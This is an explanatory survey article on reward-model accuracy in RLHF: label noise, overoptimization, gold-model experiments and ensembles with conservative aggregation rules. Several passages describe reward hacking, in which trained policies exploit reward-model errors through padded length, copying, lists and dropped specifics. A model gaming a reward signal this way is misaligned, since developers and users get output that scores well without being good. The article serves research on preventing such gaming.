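# Improving the accuracy of reward models: ensembles, label repair and alternative training objectives

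## What is a reward model, and what does its accuracy measure?

A reward model is a neural network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how highly people would rate the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on human judgments, because people cannot grade every response the training produces. The language model in training, called the policy, learns to produce responses that score well, including some that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Many researchers have tried to remove these mistakes from the reward model itself by combining several models, correcting the human labels, changing the training objective, or retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

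*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by how they produce a reward. A discriminative model outputs a number from a small scoring head on top of a language model. A generative model writes a judgment before giving a verdict or score. Implicit methods derive the reward from the probabilities that the policy assigns to responses. Developers use reward models to train policies, to select fine-tuning data, and to choose among candidate responses when a finished system answers a user.

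### The training pipeline

The best-known account of the pipeline is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how a team at OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. The team started with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs (two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one), so nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs, then used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter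 GPT-3.

Most of the responses the contractors ranked came from the supervised model. Reinforcement learning then changed that model, so the reward model had to score responses that were increasingly unlike its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

The training loss rests on Bradley and Terry's statistical model of paired comparisons, from 1952. It treats the probability that a labeler prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as the logistic function of the difference in their scores, and penalizes the reward model when it gives the labeler's actual choice a low probability:

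$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the two responses score 2 and 1. The gap of 1 means a predicted preference of 73% for the higher-scoring response; a gap of 2 would mean 88%, and a gap of 0 would mean 50%. If the labeler chose the higher-scoring response, the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If not, it is 1.31. With a gap of 5 in the wrong direction, the loss is just over 5, and it grows almost linearly as the gap widens. Training therefore changes the reward model most on pairs where it strongly favors the response the labeler rejected, even if the label is wrong, which is why mislabeled pairs can do real damage.

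Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. The constant can differ between prompts, so the loss doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same thing on every prompt. It also doesn't set a zero point, and Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

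### Ranking accuracy and its ceiling

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in S} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of held-out pairs, and guessing yields 50%. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, attribute the popularity of the measure mainly to convenience, since it needs only preference labels and no direct access to true quality. It ignores the size of the gap. A reward model that puts the better response behind by 0.01 is as wrong, for this purpose, as one that puts it behind by 10. (How well the figure predicts the quality of the trained policy is a separate matter; in their experiments the correlation stayed below 0.4.)

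Label errors limit how high measured accuracy can go. If one response in each pair is clearly better but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect reward model scores 75%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. If the true accuracy is $a$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the measured accuracy is $a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of one quarter, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 65% and one of 90% as 70%, so a 10-point improvement appears as 5 points. This flip rate is realistic. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) mislabeled 25% of their training pairs to imitate human annotators, who they report typically agree 60–75% of the time. The formula assumes that the flips are random. If labelers share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a reward model can learn it and score above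 $1-\varepsilon$ by repeating the labelers' errors.

Labels also vary because the two responses in many pairs are close in quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label 300,000 pairs in two ways. In one version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the other, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the first version. Even the model that supplied the probabilities would therefore reach a ranking accuracy of only about 66% on the random version.

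Nobody knows exactly how accurately a reward model could predict human labels. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their labels predicted their preferences with 72.4% accuracy (69.6% for contractors whose labels were not in the training data). The reward models may still have had room to improve, because the same agreement rate is compatible with different maximum accuracies. If every pair has a right answer and labelers err independently at one common rate, each label is right about 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would score about 84%. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum is 72.6%.

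Collecting several labels per pair can improve label quality. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### How the policy uses the scores

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes some responses more likely and others less. The policy gradient gives the direction of the update:

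$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the policy and $A$ is the advantage, a response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Several current algorithms estimate the average from a group of responses to the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on one of these algorithms.

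An error in one response's score can change the advantages of every response in such a group. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.5. Their mean is 0.5 and their advantages are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −2, so training suppresses the last response. If the reward model overrates that response at 1.5, the mean rises to 1.25 and the advantages become 0.75, −0.25, −0.75 and 0.25. Training then reinforces the worst response and suppresses the second best, whose score was correct. Adding the same constant to all four scores, however, would leave the advantages unchanged.

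To keep the policy near responses that the reward model can judge, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the supervised model. The logarithm's average over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.3 points of reward.

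Best-of-n sampling applies the reward model without training the policy at all. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original policy depends only on $n$. The standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 nats (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms) for choosing among 1,000 responses.

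### Overoptimization and the gold-model experiment

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. Whichever method selects for it, true quality eventually stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking in many papers. Measuring it with people is expensive because each measurement of true quality takes many new labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaced the people with a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores are defined as true quality.

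Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, and the team held back a tenth of them for testing. On the rest they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against these proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. It rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves describe the gold score:

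$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

This $\beta$ is a fitted number, unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the best attainable gold score and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000.

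Larger proxies gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the proxy, so the benefit came almost entirely through $\beta$. Policies trained against larger proxies made much the same early progress but lost less of it later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not raise the gold score, while a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. The KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, although the team warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

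They also calculated the effect of random error alone. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every point gained on the proxy is a gain in true quality. Under that model, some of the optimization is wasted, but the gold score never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so the proxies' errors must have had some other structure. A measure that only counts mistakes, such as accuracy, gives little information about that structure.

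Those experiments used GPT-3 models and noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain in gold reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well. Their theoretical argument is that $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution improves only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. If the fit held beyond the range they tested, repeating the gain from increasing comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would take more than a billion comparisons. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the exact curve may not carry over to policy training. Still,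 the result is a strong reason to look for improvements other than more labels of the same kind.

### Accurate scores, cautious scores and tolerant algorithms

To prevent overoptimization, researchers can make the scores more accurate measures of true quality. They can also lower the reward wherever it looks doubtful, or leave the scores alone and change the algorithm so that doubtful scores have less influence on the policy.

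The literature often doesn't distinguish between greater accuracy, caution and algorithms that tolerate reward errors, partly because all three help when the reward model overrates a bad response. Their effects differ when the reward model underrates a good response of an unfamiliar kind. Greater accuracy would raise the response's score. Caution would lower the score further because the response is unfamiliar, which would increase the error. A tolerant algorithm would limit the response's effect in either direction. Measuring only whether overoptimization went away cannot show which of these happened.

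Ono and colleagues instead divide methods by the stage at which they intervene. "Ante-hoc" methods change how developers build the reward model, and "post-hoc" methods change only the training of the policy. Their own method is post-hoc and gives less weight to a response when a small change in the reward model's parameters could flip the sign of the response's advantage. The division is useful, for instance, to a developer who has downloaded a reward model and cannot retrain it, but it groups methods that improve accuracy with methods that add caution.

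Three papers are the usual examples of work to make reward model scores more accurate. Wang et al. (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*) find and repair bad preference labels. Coste et al. study ensembles and add 25% label noise, and Zhang et al. (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*) study more efficient ensembles. Some of this work is also partly meant to make scores cautious. Coste et al. average the scores of several reward models to get a better estimate, but when they take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement, they deliberately accept an estimate that is too low. The "Zhang et al." that Ono et al. compare themselves with is a different paper, AdvPO, which trains the policy against a pessimistic reward derived from a single reward model.

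## Does an ensemble of reward models correct errors or only avoid them?

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, whose scores a developer combines into one reward. It helps only if the members make different mistakes. When one member overrates a bad response and four others score it correctly, the combined score is closer to the truth than that member's score. A developer can also lower the reward wherever the members disagree. This steers the policy away from those responses, including the good ones, without making the reward estimate more accurate.

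### How much error averaging removes

Suppose each of $k$ members scores a response as its true quality plus an error. Each member's errors have variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $c$. The error of the average score then has variance

$$s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With five members whose errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls to $0.2s^2$ and the typical error (the standard deviation) falls by 55%. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is $0.84s^2$ and the typical error falls by only 8%. Even with a thousand such members, the variance would be slightly more than $0.8s^2$. Averaging does not reduce an error that every member makes.

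*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same fact as an effective number of members, $k/(1+(k-1)c)$. Five members with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper also derives a limit for best-of-n sampling. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the average score's error has variance $v$, the response with the highest average score falls short of the best of the $n$ candidates by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$ in expectation. Averaging reduces $v$, which lowers this limit by 55% or 8% in the two cases above, but the limit still rises with $n$.

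The correlation in these formulas applies to a specific set of responses. Training pushes a policy toward responses on which the reward models make unusually large errors, and the members' errors may be much more strongly correlated on those responses than on ordinary text.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of the members:

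$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The variance rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer sets. Many later papers call these worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). Both rules aggregate conservatively, because disagreement lowers the reward. The mean is not conservative, since one member's large overestimate can raise it.

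The conservative rules need scores with a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't supply. If one member's scores all sit 10 points below the others', the worst-case rule always returns that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training loss whenever the two scores in a preference pair didn't sum to zero. Ranking responses to one prompt by their mean score needs no such correction, because an offset in one member's scores shifts every response's mean by the same amount.

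Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the worst case is −1. The variance is 1.44, so the variance rule (the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance) gives 0.68 at $\lambda=0.5$ and −1.48 at $\lambda=2$, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

Suppose eight members of a ten-model ensemble give a response the same score and the other two score it 3 points lower. If the eight are right, the mean is too low by 0.6 and the worst case is too low by 3. If the two are right, the mean is too high by 2.4 and the worst case is exact. The ten scores are the same either way, so neither conservative rule can identify the wrong members. Both rules assume that overrating a response does more harm than underrating it. This is often reasonable in policy training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model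 overrates, so the error recurs.

### One formula for the three rules

In June 2026 Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one expression. They treat the members' scores as a probability distribution $p$ over the true reward. An imaginary adversary may shift probability toward the low scores to make the expected reward as small as possible, but pays $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shifted distribution $Q$ and the original:

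$$\tilde r=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\right)$$

The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each score by $e^{-R_i/\beta}$ and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. In the ten-member example with $\beta=1$, this raises the combined probability of the two low scores from 20% to 83%, and the formula gives a reward of 0.43.

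A very large $\beta$ makes any shift too expensive, so the distribution stays where it was and the formula returns the mean, 1.4. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score and the formula returns the worst case, −1. For values in between, one can expand the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r=\text{mean}-\frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta}+\text{terms for skew and finer features of the distribution}$$

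Dropping the last terms leaves the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. This rule is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution, because the dropped terms are then zero. In the example the scores form two clusters, and the approximation is good only when the penalty is small. At $\beta=10$ the exact formula gives 1.32 and the variance rule 1.33, at $\beta=1$ they give 0.43 and 0.68, and at $\beta=0.25$ ($\lambda=2$) they give −0.60 and −1.48. The exact formula never gives less than the lowest score, so a variance penalty that brings the result below that score lowers it further than the members' scores support. Hahami and colleagues make this point with the same kind of ensemble, in which eight members score high and two score low.

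Hahami and colleagues also propose a default $\lambda$, set by reusing the KL penalty coefficient as $\beta$, although they note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. This default is far from the settings that have worked in practice. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make the default $\lambda=50$, but they found $\lambda=0.5$ best for best-of-n sampling. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five, Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical relative error of 71%, and multiplying such a rough estimate by 50 would overwhelm the mean. Their paper is theoretical, so the default still needs to be tested experimentally.

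Hahami and colleagues also derive the formula from a Bayesian argument instead of an adversary, but with the opposite signs, so that disagreement raises the reward. The ten scores in the example would then give 1.79 at $\beta=1$. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't require a lower reward, and the developer chooses one because a policy can learn to exploit overestimates.

### Ensembles built from one pretrained model

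Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of the gold-model experiment. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, and used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies that shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring head and the order of the data. In the runs with 25% label noise, all five members therefore learned from the same wrong labels.

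In best-of-n sampling, with $n$ up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average single proxy. The gold score rose by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning, for which the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that the gold score was lower. Under label noise, the mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1. The conservative rules stayed stable when the team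 extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and ensembles kept their advantage when the team flipped 35% of the labels. Four members did about as well as five and noticeably better than three.

The team also tracked how far the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule with $\lambda=0.1$. The members were the same in both cases, so they had not become better at scoring unusual responses. The penalty helped by keeping the policy among responses that the members scored alike, which avoided errors without correcting them.

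In one sample, the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single proxy repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma "a major hub" until the text ended. The policy trained on the variance rule gave a shorter and less repetitive answer, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south of downtown. In an ensemble of small models that contain little information about geography, no member will give the answer a lower score for the wrong distance.

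Choosing the single proxy with the lowest loss on held-out pairs would not have been a substitute for the ensemble. The proxies' losses differed slightly, and the proxy that was robust to best-of-n sampling had the highest (worst) loss, while others with lower losses overoptimized.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Penalizing disagreement helps to the extent that ensemble members disagree more about responses they score wrongly. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak link between disagreement and error. They built ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained language model to compare summaries. Each copy had its own randomly initialized scoring layer and was trained on about half of the comparisons.

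A reward model's exact error on a given pair can't be measured from human labels, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew the ensemble's training labels from those probabilities, then checked whether the ensemble's error was largest on the pairs where its members disagreed most. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, where disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

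They also tried using disagreement to choose which pairs humans should label. If an ensemble's members disagree most on pairs they haven't learned to rank, human labels should be most valuable on those pairs. In a test with 4,096 labels, choosing the pairs with the most disagreement raised ranking accuracy no more than choosing pairs at random.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, although the disagreement among its models was not very informative. Summaries with a predicted 70% chance of winning a comparison won about 70% of the time.

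This result suggests that the variance rule penalizes many responses that the ensemble scores correctly and misses many that it scores incorrectly. It doesn't refute the rule, because Gleave and Irving studied only one task and used summaries from existing collections. A policy under training produces stranger text, on which members may disagree more, and their disagreement may be a better sign of error. Coste and colleagues' policies also did improve under the penalty. Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model, and they suggested pretraining several models instead.

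### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research followed that suggestion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, used human preference labels. In a third, news summarization, the reward measured whether the source article supported the summary.

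The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries had an average ranking accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when a reward model was used to select the responses. Using a 3-billion-parameter model to select the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from that model from 0.67 to 2.88. The same summaries scored 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. Measured by the models with different pretraining, about a quarter of the apparent gain was an artifact of the model used for selection. Less than half of that discrepancy showed up in the scores from models with the same pretraining.

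Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data determine how a model behaves on similar data but leave its behavior on other data to chance. More than half the time, reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different summaries among the same 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning made their rankings differ more, especially under a weak KL penalty. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal these differences, because the models agree on those pairs.

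The team then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members differed in pretraining and one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. To judge the results, they counted how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the supervised policy. The table gives these win rates for 3-billion-parameter reward models, with each ensemble averaging its members' scores.

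| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison by prompting PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, to pick the better response. PaLM 2 also rated the single models significantly worse on both tasks. Ensembles whose members were pretrained differently again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

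In reinforcement learning, using an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. For Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the T5 judge's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the ensemble. With the largest models, the same change still raised the score. However, evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the T5 judge, which is a reason for caution about any ensemble result that depends on a judge trained on the same labels as the reward models.

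Pretraining five language models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times. Most later work has looked for sources of variety that need less compute, which the next section covers.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also read what the trained policies wrote, and identified five habits that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- The dialogue policy turned answers into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them, and the share rose to roughly 50% under the ensemble.
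- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied longer passages from the post. The longest stretch shared with the source doubled.
- News summaries became very short when the reward was factual consistency.
- They dropped numbers, since a summary with few specifics has little in it to contradict the source.

The team had trained each policy on the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining. The individual models also rewarded the same habits of length, copying and list use when the team trained policies on them one at a time, so averaging their scores did not penalize those habits. The human data contained a slight preference in the same direction for length and copying, which training amplified enormously. The team detected no such preference for lists.

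Their explanation is distance from the training data. Ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, where small differences in what each member has learned change the classification. Far from the data, where reinforcement learning moves the policy, members can all extrapolate in the same direction and agree on a wrong answer.

Greater variety among an ensemble's members doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) judged whether solutions to grade-school math problems were right. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". The policy's accuracy rose at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept climbing. The test was unfavorable to the ensemble, because the judges were general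 language models not trained on preference data and one of them was the policy itself. But the other three were fixed models from other developers, and they didn't prevent the decline.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no formula for combining the scores can detect an error that every member shares. Suppose all five members give a response 3. The response may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 1 but have a quality that raises every member's score by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so the mean, the worst case, the variance rule and the formula of Hahami and colleagues all return 3. Distinguishing the cases requires either information from outside the ensemble, such as a check of the final answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

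Their analysis also connects disagreement to the formula for averaging. With the members' scores on a common scale, the expected variance among them on a response is

$$s^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-c)$$

The expected squared difference between a member's score and the average score, plus the variance of the average score's error, equals exactly $s^2$, the variance of a single member's error. For five members with a correlation of 0.8, the two parts are $0.16s^2$ and $0.84s^2$. Averaging removes only the first part, which appears as disagreement among the members. The conservative rules also respond to disagreement. If an ensemble's members rarely disagree, they may be very accurate or may share nearly all their errors, and a developer can't determine which from the scores alone.

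Afrin and Shihab measured how much error reward models share in practice by combining four models from three families and comparing their scores with those of a held-out model from a fourth. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 models with independent errors, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.55 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent may be somewhat higher, because they also show that random error in the held-out model cannot be distinguished from error shared by every member. The choice of held-out model mattered a great deal. Scores from two candidates had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

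### How much of the gain is accuracy

Comparing results against the mean roughly separates gains in accuracy from gains due to caution. Averaging adds no caution, so any improvement from one reward model to the mean of five comes from more accurate scores. Any further improvement from the mean to a conservative rule comes from caution. Coste and colleagues report how often the gold model scored each ensemble's final responses higher than those from a single proxy model. A rate of 50% would mean no gain. The figures below are for noisy labels.

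| Use of the reward | Size of each proxy | Mean | Variance rule ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, the mean accounted for between two thirds and 95% of the gain over 50%. In reinforcement learning with PPO, it accounted for almost none of the gain with the smallest proxies and a little under half with the largest. The PPO figures vary by three or four points depending on which single proxy is the opponent, so the shares are approximate, but the difference between the two methods is large. Best-of-n sampling selects only from responses that the original policy was already likely to produce. On those responses the members' errors differ, so averaging cancels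 some of them. PPO can move the policy toward whatever raises the mean, including responses that one member scores far too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues found much less benefit from conservative rules. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. With the largest reward models and different pretraining, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, the mean minus one standard deviation won 89.5%, and the worst case won 88.3%. In best-of-n sampling, conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller models on Reddit summaries. In reinforcement learning with the largest models and different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation made little difference. At the weakest KL penalty, the T5 judge's score for Reddit summaries was 1.73 with a single large model, 2.37 with the ensemble mean, and 2.40 with the standard deviation subtracted.

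Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels as they were. The largest reward models in the Google experiments were more than twice the size of the largest proxies in the others. Members with different pretraining also make more varied errors, so averaging removes more of them and leaves less for caution to do. The results fit a simple pattern, in which caution matters most when the reward models are small, similar to one another and trained on poor labels. (Later studies compare the variance rule with reinforcement learning algorithms designed for the same problem.)

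Averaging reward models may make the scores more realistic more than it improves the choice of responses. In the test with four reward models, Afrin and Shihab measured how much the ensemble overrated the response it selected from 32 candidates, and how far that response fell short of the best candidate. Going from one model to four reduced the overrating by 33% for one policy and 46% for another, but reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10% and 16%.

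A stricter test used math problems, where the correct answer is known. Five reward models chose among 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 problems. Choosing by mean score found a correct solution for 12 problems. The worst-case rule, a variance penalty and a rule that weighted members by the correlation of their errors each found one for 13, and the single model that had done best on separate data found one for 9. None of these rules differed reliably from the mean. However, the mean of all five had a success rate 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct solution among the candidates, and every rule failed to pick one for at least 31 of those 44. The policy was tiny and rarely right, which limits what this test can establish about larger systems.

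In these experiments, most of an ensemble's benefit in best-of-n sampling came from more accurate scores. In reinforcement learning, the proportion depended on the reward models. Caution accounted for at least half of the benefit in Coste and colleagues' experiments, which used similar proxies and noisy labels, but almost none with Eisenstein and colleagues' largest and most varied ensembles.

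## Can the benefit of an ensemble be had at lower cost?

An ensemble of five separate reward models needs about five times as much compute and memory as a single one, because the developer has to fine-tune five language models, keep all of them in memory during reinforcement learning, and pass every response through each. At two bytes per parameter, one 7-billion-parameter reward model takes up 14 GB and five take up 70 GB. PPO also needs memory for the policy, the reference model and a value model, which predicts the reward while a response is still incomplete. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 24 GPUs, two of which held the reward model. Five separate reward models of that size would have needed about ten GPUs, raising the total by a third.

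Most cheaper designs let the members share parameters. Others give up the ensemble and estimate uncertainty from a single model.

### Ensembles that share a backbone

Most of a reward model is its backbone, the Transformer network inherited from a language model. The backbone converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a small linear layer, called the head, converts the features into a score. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a full ensemble with two designs that keep only one copy of the backbone. The linear-layer ensemble puts several heads on one backbone and trains the heads and backbone together. The LoRA-based ensemble gives each member its own head and its own small set of changes to the backbone.

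LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a language model cheaply. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

With $d=4096$ and $r=16$, the correction has 131,072 trainable parameters, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ normally starts at zero, so each member's backbone is initially identical to the shared one. Together, the corrections for all the layers form an adapter.

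The table gives the cost of five members with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, if each adapter is 1% of the size of the backbone.

| Design | Parameters | Memory | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | 35 billion | 70 GB | 5 |
| LoRA-based ensemble | 7.35 billion | 14.7 GB | 5 |
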